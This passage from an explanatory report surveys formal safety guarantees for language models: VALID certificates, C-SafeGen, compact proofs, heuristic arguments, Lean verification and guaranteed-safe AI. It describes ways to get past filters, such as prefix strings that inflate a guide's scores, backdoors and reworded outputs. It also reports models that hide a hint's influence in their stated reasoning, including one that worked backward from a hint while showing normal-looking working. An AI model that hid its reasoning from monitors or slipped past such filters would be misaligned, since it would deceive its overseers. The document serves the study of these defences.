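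The operator first sorts responses into three groups. The target domain contains what the product is for, such as answers to medical questions. The forbidden set contains off-topic responses that could do harm or that people would have a reason to seek. Everything else is off-topic but harmless, such as "The sky is blue" repeated three times. Emde and colleagues suggest that an operator might even forbid love poems, because many users would ask for them and the operator would pay for the computing.

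They define two guarantees. An atomic certificate is an upper limit on the probability of one particular response, whatever the prompt. A domain certificate is an upper limit that applies to each forbidden response separately. If M(y | x) is the probability that the finished system returns response y to prompt x, a domain certificate of size ε means that

M(y | x) ≤ ε for every prompt x and every forbidden response y

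### How VALID filters a response

VALID uses two models. The large model is an ordinary language model such as Llama. The guide is a much smaller model that the operator trains from scratch on text from the target domain. For each request, VALID follows these steps.

1. The large model reads the prompt x and proposes a response y, which is N tokens long.
2. VALID records L(y | x), the probability that the large model gave to this response.
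3. The guide calculates G(y), the probability that it would have written the same response. It never sees the prompt.
4. VALID returns the response if L(y | x) / G(y) is at most 2^(kN), where k is a threshold that the operator chooses.
5. Otherwise VALID discards the response and asks the large model for another. After T failed attempts, it declines to answer.

The paper writes the rule in step 4 as log(L(y | x) / G(y)) ≤ kN without giving the base of the logarithm. The bound it derives requires base 2.

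A sensible medical answer is fairly likely under both models, so its ratio is small. A plan for tax fraud is likely only under the large model, so its ratio is huge. The limit grows with N because the gap between the models compounds with every token, so a fixed limit would reject long medical answers.

The guide doesn't need to generate text well, since it only scores the large model's output. In a toy task that involved sorting numbers, a small model trained only on the target task completed 60% to 67% of sequences correctly, compared with 91% to 93% for the larger model.

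### Why the prompt drops out

On any one attempt, the large model proposes y with probability L(y | x). VALID returns y only if it passes the test in step 4, which we can rearrange as

L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y)

If y fails the test, the chance that VALID returns it is zero. If y passes, the chance on that attempt is L(y | x), which is no more than the right-hand side. The limit therefore holds in both cases. With up to T attempts, the chances add up to at most T times as much:

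M(y | x) ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y)

The right-hand side doesn't contain x. The prompt can change what the large model proposes, but it can't change the guide's score.

The following example is based on the per-token probabilities that Emde and colleagues use to illustrate the method, with ten-token responses, a threshold of k = 2 and a single attempt.

| | Medical answer | Tax-fraud answer |
|---|---|---|
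| Large model's probability per token | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Guide's probability per token | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Ratio for the whole response | 1,024 | 10 billion |
| Highest ratio allowed, 2^(2 × 10) | about 1 million | about 1 million |
| Decision | Return | Discard |
| Bound under any prompt | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 trillion |

If an attacker finds a prompt that makes the large model 90% likely to give the tax-fraud answer, the ratio rises to about 10²⁰, so VALID still discards the answer. To get it past the filter, the attacker needs a prompt that lowers the large model's probability of writing it to about 1 in 100 trillion or less, and the model would then almost never propose it.

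A longer answer can make the bound stronger or weaker. In the example, each extra token of the tax-fraud answer multiplies the bound by 2² × 0.01, or 0.04. If the guide gave each token a probability of 0.3 instead, each extra token would multiply the bound by 1.2, and the bound would soon pass 1 and guarantee nothing.

### How small the bounds were

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on three subjects. The guides used the design of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

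| Permitted subject | Large model | Size of guide | Off-topic test material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 34 million parameters | Film reviews, general sentences, an old Bible |
| Computer science news | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 109 million parameters | The same, plus posts on other subjects |
| Medical questions | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 184 million parameters | Answers to non-medical questions |

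They set the threshold so that VALID wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic responses. For all three subjects, 95% of the off-topic responses then had a bound below 1 in 10 billion.

That number is less impressive than it looks, because any particular long text is improbable, whatever its subject. So Emde and colleagues also compared each bound with the probability that the large model would give the same response to an ordinary prompt. In the medical test, the bound was at least two million times lower for 99% of off-topic responses, and typically about 10²⁴ times lower.

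Those responses came from existing datasets. When Llama wrote the responses itself, the results were more mixed. With 10% of on-topic answers rejected, the typical bound was about 10³³ times lower than the response's ordinary probability, but for a tenth of the off-topic responses it was at least 100 million times higher. With one attempt, VALID returns any response whose bound is above its ordinary probability, so it would have returned at least one in ten off-topic answers. With only 1% of on-topic answers rejected, it would have returned more than half. The guarantee still holds, because each of those exact texts was very unlikely to begin with, but a system can have strong certificates for most responses and still go off topic regularly.

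### The cost in refused answers

The strength of a domain certificate depends on its worst case, so the operator has to lower the threshold until even the most probable forbidden response meets the limit. The medical system had to reject about 15% of genuine medical answers to bring the probability of every off-topic test response below 1 in 100,000.

Emde and colleagues also used PubMedQA, a set of questions drawn from biomedical research papers. Llama alone answered 73.4% of them correctly. With a certificate of 1 in 100,000 the score fell to 66.7%, and with 1 in 10 billion it fell to 47.7%. To score a point, Llama had to choose the right short answer and VALID had to accept the benchmark's own long answer, so the test didn't measure the quality of the answers a user would receive.

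The system did much worse on the medical questions in MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams. It scored 14.1% with a certificate of 1 in 10 billion, and only 37.1% even with the limit set to 1, which guarantees nothing about the worst response. Emde and colleagues attribute this to differences between the exam questions and the research text they trained the guide on. A guide learns the style of its training text as well as the subject, so a health service would need one trained on the kind of plain answers it wants patients to get.

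Making five attempts roughly halved the rate of wrongly refused answers at most thresholds, while making the bound only five times weaker. Repeated attempts don't help at temperature 0, because the large model generates the same response every time.

### Particular strings, not meanings

VALID's bound applies to an exact sequence of tokens. A certificate for one set of instructions for tax fraud covers only that wording, and a version with one synonym changed needs a separate certificate. Anyone with the guide can calculate the bound for a given text, but they can't list every text that explains tax fraud.

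This matters when an operator chooses ε. Emde and colleagues describe a system that handles ten requests a second, or about 315 million a year, whose operator can tolerate one forbidden response a year. They recommend an ε of about one in a billion, which is small enough if only one text is forbidden. But a text with 20 places where either of two words would fit has more than a million possible wordings. If each wording had a probability of one in a billion, the total would be about one in a thousand, and the certificate would allow some 300,000 forbidden responses a year.

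Adding up the bounds for every forbidden text would solve this problem, but Emde and colleagues call that sum intractable because the number of texts grows exponentially with length and nobody can define the forbidden set precisely. They instead certify a finite sample of off-topic responses. The guarantee is certain only for the texts in that sample, and the operator has to assume that the sample's worst case is representative of the rest.

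An attacker can look for texts that the sample missed. For example, they could prompt the large model to begin its response with a string of symbols that makes the guide score the rest too highly. The formula would still hold for that text, but the bound might be too large to be useful. Emde and colleagues consider this attack difficult, since the attacker can't see the guide's scores and the guide wasn't trained on text about the forbidden subject.

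Short responses are also hard to certify. "10 million people every year" could answer a question about tourism or about a disease, and the guide can't distinguish the two. The researchers removed such ambiguous responses from the off-topic medical set and focused on responses of at least ten tokens.

### Topic, not truth

Because the guide never sees the prompt, VALID can't check whether a response answers the question. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that says "Once a year," which is a good answer if the user asked how often to file a tax report but a bad one if they asked how often to shower. They suggest training the large model to repeat the subject of the question in its answer.

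VALID doesn't check whether a medical answer is correct either. "Take two tablets a day" and "Take twenty tablets a day" are both medical text, and a small guide may give them similar scores. The paper accordingly describes VALID as a way of shushing a model rather than aligning it. For a health chatbot, the most dangerous answers are probably wrong medical ones, which fall inside the permitted domain.

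VALID suits a product with a narrow purpose. It limits the product much as a medical-device manufacturer's statement of intended use does, except that software enforces the limit. It is of little use to a general assistant, whose permitted domain includes tax, chemistry, love poems and nearly everything else. A guide trained on all of that would be a small general language model, and its scores would no longer separate permitted subjects from forbidden ones. Theoretical results based on common cryptographic assumptions also rule out an efficient filter that catches every harmful output of every model.

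### Which training data has to be known

The operator doesn't need to know what data the large model was trained on. Suppose the model has a backdoor that makes it write instructions for tax fraud. The trigger is part of the prompt, so the bound for any given set of instructions is the same with or without the trigger. Like BEAVER, though, VALID needs the large model's exact probabilities.

The guide's training data matters more. The theorem doesn't depend on it, but the operator can't score every forbidden text, and the main reason to expect low scores for the unscored ones is that the guide never learned from anything like them. If its training data included a few hundred pages about tax fraud, the guide might score such texts highly, and a sample without any of them would not reveal the problem.

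A guide's training data can be small enough to check. The medical guide's training started with about 200,000 question-answer pairs, which one person could read in about 3,300 hours at one pair a minute. However, Emde and colleagues then trained it further on Llama's answers to medical questions. Someone would have to check those answers too, because the operator may not know what data Llama was trained on.

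### C-SafeGen: bounding the average risk

VALID can't filter by harm because its guide only recognises a subject. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) instead uses a guardrail model, a classifier that estimates how likely a text is to be unsafe. The paper defines the risk of a response as this estimate, which ranges from 0 to 1.

C-SafeGen checks a response while the large model is writing it. Whenever the model seems to have finished a claim, usually at the end of a sentence or line, the guardrail scores the text so far. If the text doesn't score as safe enough, C-SafeGen deletes the latest claim and has the model write another. If the model gets stuck, C-SafeGen adds random noise to the model's stored calculations to push it towards something different.

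The bound comes from a test. The operator runs the system on N calibration prompts and finds the average risk, a. For a chosen chance of error δ, it then looks for the true average risk b, higher than a, at which

a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) = ln(1/δ)/N

With 500 prompts, an average risk of 5% and a 5% chance of error, b is just under 8%. A second formula, based on the binomial distribution, gives about 7.5%, and C-SafeGen uses the lower figure.

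This is a confidence bound on the average risk over prompts. The proof doesn't support a bound on the risk for each prompt, although the theorem's wording suggests one. An average of 5% could mean a small risk on every prompt or near-certain harm on one prompt in 20. The bound does cover all the harm the guardrail can recognise, however it is worded, whereas each VALID certificate covers only one text.

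Kang and colleagues tested C-SafeGen on two Llama models with harmful requests and attack strings. It had the lowest measured risk and the lowest bound on risk of the six methods they compared. When they chose settings meant to keep the risk below 10%, the measured risk stayed under that limit every time. C-SafeGen took about seven seconds per request, or less than five when it reused earlier calculations, while generating ten responses and picking the safest took more than 40.

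The guarantee assumes that future prompts resemble the calibration prompts, and Kang and colleagues warn that new kinds of questions or attacks may break it. Like BEAVER's bounds, the guarantee is also only as reliable as its oracle, which here is the guardrail.

A separate theorem states that deleting unsafe claims leaves the relative probabilities of acceptable responses unchanged. The theorem assumes that a guardrail that flags part of a response would also flag the whole response. That isn't always true. A guardrail might flag "Some people say bleach cures infections" but accept the whole response if it continues "This is false, and drinking bleach can kill you."

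Even with that assumption, the theorem seems to fail in simple cases. Suppose a model is equally likely to open with sentence A or sentence B, both safe. After A, only one continuation in ten is safe, while after B they all are. A should then open about 9% of complete safe responses. But C-SafeGen rewrites only the latest claim, so when a response opens with A, it keeps A and retries the continuation until it finds a safe one. As a result, A opens half of the responses. The risk bound still holds because it comes from measurements of the system's actual output.

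## Compact proofs: turning an explanation of a model into a guarantee

BEAVER and VALID use a model's output probabilities without analyzing how the model calculates them. Dijkstra advised reasoning from a device's structure, which for a neural network means working out what its weights do. Mechanistic interpretability aims to do this by explaining a network in terms of the computations its parts perform.

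Such an explanation can sound right and still be wrong. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed a strict test: using the explanation to prove how often the network gives the right answer. Someone who understands a network should be able to prove this without running it on every input.

### A network that finds the largest number

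Gross and colleagues trained 151 very small transformers (the kind of network behind most language models) to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network started from different random weights. On average, they got 99.92% of the 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs right.

The networks rely on a step called attention, which gives each of the four numbers a weight and blends information from them in those proportions. Larger numbers get more weight. Each increase of one multiplies the weight by about 3.4, so 40 gets about 140 times as much weight as 36. The network then copies the number with the most weight to its output. The order of the numbers hardly matters, since average accuracy was still 99.93% when the researchers removed the part of the attention calculation that depends on order.

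This explanation is less accurate for numbers below about seven, because the copying is unreliable there. That matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 0.01% of inputs.

### Skipping cases

Each theorem states that a particular network is right on at least a certain share of all inputs. The proof first shows that a calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any network with this design, then applies that calculation to the particular network's weights to get the guaranteed share. The calculation is by far the longer part, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations it takes.

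The longest proof is brute force, which runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding.

A shorter proof uses the fact that attention blends its inputs. In the input 12, 5, 40, 30, the largest number is 40, and 30 matters because the network makes its prediction at the last position. A blend of 12 and 5 can't push the output further toward a wrong answer than the worse of the two would alone. So if the network is right on inputs made only from 40, 30 and 12, and on inputs made only from 40, 30 and 5, it must also be right on the input that contains all four. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers, assuming the worst order for each. Gross and colleagues call this proof cubic because the number of cases grows with the cube of the number of possible values.

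Even shorter proofs, called sub-cubic, also use the finding that the network gives little weight to numbers well below the largest. If the largest number is 40, the proof might treat all numbers up to 36 as one group and assume that the most misleading of them is present. It doesn't try to prove that the network answers correctly when another number is too close to the largest. In the network the researchers studied most closely, this left about 7% of inputs unproved.

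The researchers tried 102 proof strategies on each network. The table gives averages over the 151 networks for six of them.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with shared terms bounded separately | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with attention reduced to its main pattern | 4 million | 67.5% |
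| Sub-cubic, with each part of attention simplified before combining | 2 million | 31.6% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less arithmetic than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The gap comes from inputs on which the proof could not show that the network was right, not from inputs the network got wrong. Cutting the arithmetic by another factor of 16 lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 points. The last two strategies were meant to save more arithmetic, but the researchers found no shortcut for checking the copying step, so at this size they saved little or nothing.

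The third and fourth rows differ because of a common problem with worst-case reasoning. Suppose one part of a network adds y to a score and another part subtracts y, where y is between 0 and 10. The total is always zero. But a proof that takes the worst case of each part separately uses y = 0 for the first and y = 10 for the second, so it can only show that the total is at least −10. Grouping the shared terms avoids much of this error, and here it doubled the proved accuracy.

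The advantage over brute force grows with the length of the input. With 20 numbers instead of four, there are about 10³⁶ inputs, and running them all would take about 10²¹ times as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The cubic proof took under two minutes and established an average accuracy of at least 88.4%.

A proof can therefore cover far more inputs than anyone could test, and it doesn't require any training data. But this task can be specified in one line, unlike harm, and 88.4% accuracy would be poor for safety. Like Reluplex's proofs, these also have a small gap because they don't fully account for rounding in the computer's arithmetic.

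### How small errors accumulate

Each network sets its attention scores by multiplying four matrices, or grids of numbers. Nearly all of the result follows the rule that larger input numbers get higher scores. After Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns, the remainder looked like noise.

In the network they studied most closely, this noise could shift one number's score relative to another's by at most 1.85. Raising a number by one raises its score by about 7, so the noise is too small to change which number gets the most weight. Proving this without multiplying the matrices in full is much harder.

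| How the noise is bounded | Largest shift allowed | Equivalent change in the number |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices and measure the result | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply the matrices, then apply a standard limit | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Apply that limit to each matrix, then multiply the limits | 43 | 6 |
| Apply a cheaper limit to each matrix, then multiply | 2,732 | 390 |

The last bound is useless because the inputs only go up to 63. A cleverer method lowered the bound to 5.67 without multiplying all four matrices together.

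The bounds are loose because a proof has to cover the case where unexplained errors combine in the worst possible way. A hundred errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 10, but if the signs are unknown, the proven bound has to be 100. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel, and if so, there may be no short proof either.

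Depth makes the problem worse. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how one could in principle build a compact proof for a network with many layers. The proof would carry an error limit from each layer to the next:

error after this layer ≤ K × error after the previous layer + new error

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K were 2 in each of 32 layers, an error in the first layer's input could grow about four billion times by the last layer's output.

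### Progress on larger models

Researchers have since extended compact proofs to other small networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives a formal proof for a network that does clock arithmetic (where 9 + 5 = 2, for example). This network contains a type of layer that language models use but Gross and colleagues had left out. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds small subnetworks of image models that provably match the full model, but only across limited regions of input.

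In September 2026, Ladner and Althoff reported in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* what they believe are the first formal guarantees for mechanistic interpretability of large language models. They studied five small ones, including GPT-2. Researchers often explain such models by training a simpler network, with internal features that people can label, to imitate part of the model. In one example, a request activated features about cultivating a pathogen. When the request was slightly reworded but kept the same meaning, the main features were about workplace culture, so an auditor who relied on them would have let it through.

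Ladner and Althoff tested how stable the features were by replacing a single word with a synonym. In the worst layer of GPT-2, one type of stand-in kept only about 8 or 9 of its 20 strongest features. For small changes to given sentences, they could guarantee in one layer that just two or three of the top 20 features would remain, with no proof either way for the rest. Some of the instability may come from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next word after 21% of the one-word swaps.

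Retraining the stand-in lowered the proven limit on how much it can differ from GPT-2 by about 90%. But the proofs cover one layer at a time and only sentences close to the ones tested, because the verification software can't yet handle a whole model. They also don't show whether the model's answers are safe, only how closely the stand-in matches the model.

Proofs are much easier for a network that follows a known plan from the start, though no such plan exists for a chatbot. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the weights of 15 small networks from plain-language specifications, with no training data. They certified 12 of the networks on every input in a stated domain, in one case after a small correction. The largest domain had 10¹⁶ inputs, yet each certificate took a minute or less. The certificates also hold for the rounded arithmetic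 the computer actually uses.

### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that funded Gross and colleagues' project, is working on an alternative called heuristic arguments. These estimate a network's behaviour from its weights without proving that the estimate is right. For example, if a calculation has a hundred errors of size 1, a proof has to allow for a total of 100 in case they all point the same way, while a heuristic argument can treat them as unrelated and predict a total of about 10, because unrelated errors partly cancel.

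*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes the center's method for simple networks. The method starts with a mathematical description of the inputs, such as random numbers that follow a bell curve, and calculates, layer by layer, roughly how the network's internal values will be distributed. A basic version tracks the averages of these values and how the values vary together, and versions that use more computation add finer details of the distribution's shape. At the last layer, the method estimates the average output without running the network on any input.

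Wu and colleagues tested this method on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each. For the same amount of computing, it beat random sampling, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was greatest for rare events. For example, if an output follows a bell curve, it will be more than five standard deviations above average only about once in 3.5 million runs, but a formula gives that probability immediately.

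These results are far from covering a chatbot. The networks were untrained, with random weights, and the theorems about accuracy concern the average over such networks, so the estimate for any one network could be wrong. Training creates connections between a network's parts, and a method that treats those parts as unrelated could miss them, which would be especially dangerous if one were a backdoor. The method also needs an exact description of the inputs. Wu and colleagues suggest that such a description may be possible for board games or formal mathematics, but nobody has one for what people type into a chatbot.

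### What usually counts as an explanation

Most explanations that users see are much less demanding and account for one answer after the model has given it. Feature-importance methods such as SHAP, which the MHRA's workshop considered, do this by scoring each word's importance. Many chatbots also write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer.

An explanation of one answer, however convincing, doesn't show how a network behaves on other inputs. Suppose a network meant to find the largest number reads 12, 5, 30, 40 and answers 40. An importance score attributes the answer mostly to the 40, and a chatbot might explain that 40 is the largest number. Both explanations also fit a network that copies the last number, which would be right on only about 26% of inputs. No compact proof could guarantee higher accuracy for that network, because the proof has to account for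 every input.

This is why *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations. An accurate explanation gives a tight bound, and a simple one gives a short proof. Gross and colleagues found some support for this. When a network's attention scores fitted the simple pattern more closely, proofs of the same length generally gave better bounds.

### Whether stated reasoning is faithful

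Stated reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Researchers often test this by asking a question with and without a hint, such as "I think the answer is B, but I'm not sure." If the hint changes the model's answer to B, faithful reasoning should mention the hint.

Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint in 2025. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that the models disclosed using a hint in well under 20% of cases.

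Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested explanations that a model gives when asked afterwards. They used exam questions with added cues such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)", and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, with the user's own opinion added. They sampled answers with and without the cue to find out whether it had made a difference. The 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 was right 59% of the time about whether the cue had influenced its answer. Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the transcript, was right 64% of the time. After training on other explanations of its behaviour, Qwen3.5 reached 68%.

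*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites Zaman and Srivastava's caution that hint tests may make models look worse than they are. A model can follow a simple hint without working anything out, so its written reasoning may not show the hint's influence. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) compared such hints with ones that require a calculation to get the answer. Across eleven models, the reasoning revealed more when the model had to do the calculation. A plan that takes many steps may therefore be easier to spot in a model's reasoning than a simple bias, but a proof can't rely on this tendency.

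### Partial explanations can still find faults

An explanation doesn't have to cover every input to be useful, because one confirmed failure is enough to show a fault.

Karvonen and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 3 to explain some code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). Despite the names of its inputs, randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses. To test whether the names might be causing the error, the researchers renamed the inputs a and b, and Gemma then got the range wrong in 1 of 30 responses. They used software agents to run thousands of investigations like this, and each complete one cost about $1 to $2.

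Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent three tools for reading a model's internal activity and asked it to predict whether a change to a prompt would change the model's behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions. The same kinds of tools have helped in auditing games, in which researchers train a model to hide a quirk and auditors try to find it. Karvonen and colleagues think that implanted quirks stand out because they introduce ideas that aren't in the prompt, whereas ordinary mistakes usually come from something in the prompt.

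Internal analysis can also reveal that a model's stated reasoning is false. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes a model that was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. Its written working looked normal, but an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backward from the 4, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 that would lead to it.

Testers can also use an explanation to choose inputs. The network that finds the largest number is unreliable at copying numbers below seven, so a tester should try inputs whose numbers are all below seven, such as 3, 1, 5, 2. A random test of 1,000 inputs would probably include none of these.

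## Machine-checked outputs: proving the answer instead of the model

If nobody can explain a language model well enough to prove much about it, one option is to check each of its outputs instead. This works best in mathematics, where a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it and a computer can check every step.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. A theorem has to be stated exactly, with a definition for every term. Its proof has to derive that statement from axioms and earlier theorems using a fixed set of logical rules, and a small part of Lean called the kernel checks each step. People and models usually write proofs with the help of automated search tools, but the kernel also checks whatever those tools produce, so a fault in a tool can't get a false theorem accepted unless the kernel has a bug too.

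An author can mark a gap in a proof with the word "sorry", and Lean will still process the file, with a warning. When OpenAI published ten results by an internal version of its Astra model in August 2026, the Lean files contained no "sorry", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026). A careful reader would also check for added axioms, because an author who assumes something false can prove anything from it.

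### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of the results without one could contain errors.

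The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 more. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the three, and the other two depended on that argument. A human reader can easily miss a wrong sign, but Lean's kernel would reject the step. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he is worried about the majority that have no Lean proof. Without one, somebody has to read the argument. In February, OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research-level problems and wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

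When a result has a Lean proof, its correctness doesn't depend on the model's training data or on how the model would respond to any other prompt. The kernel reads only the statement, the proof, and the definitions and earlier theorems they use. If the model learned from textbooks full of mistakes, or someone planted a backdoor that makes it write invalid proofs whenever a prompt mentions prime numbers, the model might fail more often, but the kernel would still reject the invalid proofs.

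The proof itself does have to be available to whoever checks it. Later in October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists examines it. Until it is released, other mathematicians can't check it by hand or by computer.

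A checked proof also doesn't show how the model found it. OpenAI has said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

### Proving that a program sorts a list

Lean can also check proofs about software. Suppose a model writes a function that sorts a list of numbers by insertion. The function takes the numbers one at a time and puts each into its place in a new list, so that the new list is always in order. A proof that the function correctly sorts every list has three steps.

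1. An empty list is in order.
2. Putting a number into its place in an ordered list gives an ordered list that contains the new number and everything that was there before.
3. So if the function sorts every list of some length correctly, it also sorts every list that is one number longer.

These steps start from the empty list and cover lists of one number, then two, and so on, so the proof covers infinitely many inputs.

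But it establishes only the property that someone wrote down. The table shows how a faulty function can satisfy an incomplete statement.

| Stated property | Faulty function that satisfies it | Its output for 3, 1, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The output is in ascending order | Always returns an empty list | (empty) |
| It also contains every number in the input and no others | Drops repeated numbers | 1, 3 |
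| It also contains each number as often as the input does | None | 1, 3, 3 |

The last version allows only one output for each list, so no wrong answer can pass, but it doesn't limit how long the function takes. A function that tried every possible order until it found the right one would pass, but could take 77 years to sort 20 different numbers at a billion orders per second.

A statement that fully defines sorting for numbers may still not fit the purpose. A hospital that sorts patients by urgency probably wants equally urgent patients to stay in order of arrival. If the statement mentions only urgency, a function that puts the latest arrival first among equally urgent patients can pass. The kernel can't detect the omission because it checks the proof only against the written statement.

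If the model writes the statement as well as the proof, its training matters again, because it may have learned to choose statements that are easy to prove. Someone who can read Lean then has to compare the statement, and any definitions it relies on, with what the user wanted. This is usually much less work than reading the proof. The statement for the sorting function takes a line or two, however long the proof is.

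### When the proof and the paper differ

Most people will read about a result in an ordinary-language account, which the kernel doesn't check. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show how such an account can be wrong even when the result is true. They took a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and wrote a wrong proof of it. Their proof rewrote the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but when x is 0 this equals −1 and the original equals 1.

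They then asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to turn this argument into Lean. The model returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)². This happened because the model revises its code until Lean accepts it, and nothing in that procedure requires it to keep the original reasoning. Anyone who saw only that the Lean code had passed might wrongly conclude that the original argument was right.

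Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. One estimate in the paper assumes control of four more derivatives of the input than of the output, while the closest Lean theorem assumes five and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument.

They don't claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the main theorem is correct. Hansen told Hindustan Times that the code probably does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. In safety work too, a proof covers only the exact file someone checked. If a company verifies a program, the proof doesn't cover a faster version it ships later or a plain-English summary it gives customers.

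Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithfully translating mathematical text into Lean is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Like Rice's theorem, this rules out a method that works in every case, but a person can still check whether one short statement means what they intended.

### From proofs to actions

Some researchers want AI systems to provide proofs for what they do in the physical world as well. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed running powerful AI only on hardware and software that come with proofs that they meet human requirements. The AI could write the proofs itself, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one.

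Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues developed the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their proposal has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The proof doesn't have to promise that harm is impossible. It can instead put an upper limit on its probability.

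Suppose an AI controls the valve on a 100-litre water tank. In the world model, the tank now holds between 68 and 72 litres, and the open valve adds between 8 and 11 litres a minute. The specification requires that the tank never overflow. If the AI proposes opening the valve for two minutes, the level can reach at most 72 + 2 × 11 = 94 litres, so the verifier allows it. Opening the valve for three minutes could raise the level to 105 litres, so the verifier rejects it, even though the tank probably wouldn't overflow.

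The verifier's calculation doesn't depend on why the AI made a proposal. Even if poisoned data had trained the AI to flood buildings, the verifier would still reject the three-minute proposal. But the specification doesn't forbid leaving the tank empty, so an AI trained to cut off the water could keep the valve closed.

The system also needs something safe to do when it can't find a proof. OpenAI's model could fail on thousands of mathematical problems without hurting anyone. A tank controller can usually close the valve, but an aircraft in flight has no equivalent, so its designers would need a backup controller they already trust.

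### What has been built

Software verification is the most advanced part of this work, and it began long before language models. In 2009 Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of C code, does what its specification says. The proof took about 20 person-years. The team had to assume that the hardware worked correctly, and the original proof also assumed that the compiler did.

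Language models could greatly reduce the work of writing such proofs. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave models formal specifications and asked them for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose checker fills in many steps automatically, and on 27% of those in Lean. The tasks differed between languages, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. The models also didn't have to write the specifications themselves.

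For physical systems, the largest effort is the UK's Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple designed it, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, committed £59 million to it. The plan was for AI to help experts write world models and specifications, and then to produce controllers with proofs for jobs such as balancing an electricity grid. ARIA calls the system that would check these controllers a gatekeeper.

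ARIA later dropped its plan to fund a new organisation for the machine-learning part, because general-purpose models were improving so quickly. It put more effort into the mathematical tools, which are useful whichever company's model writes the proofs. A gatekeeper that could run a national grid is still a goal, and nobody has publicly demonstrated one.

### Dickson's objections

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Andrew Dickson, 2024) argued that a proof is about symbols, and its conclusions apply to the world only as far as the symbols describe it accurately. If a surge in pressure pushes 15 litres a minute through the valve, the approved two-minute opening could take the tank to 102 litres and make it overflow, even though the proof contains no mistake. Someone also has to measure the starting level, and keep measuring as the sensor drifts and the valve wears.

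A tank is simple, and Dickson was more concerned about biological or social threats. Proving that a new strand of DNA could never be used to harm anyone would require a model of the human body far more detailed than any that exists. Nobody has an accurate world model or an agreed specification for manipulation or political unrest.

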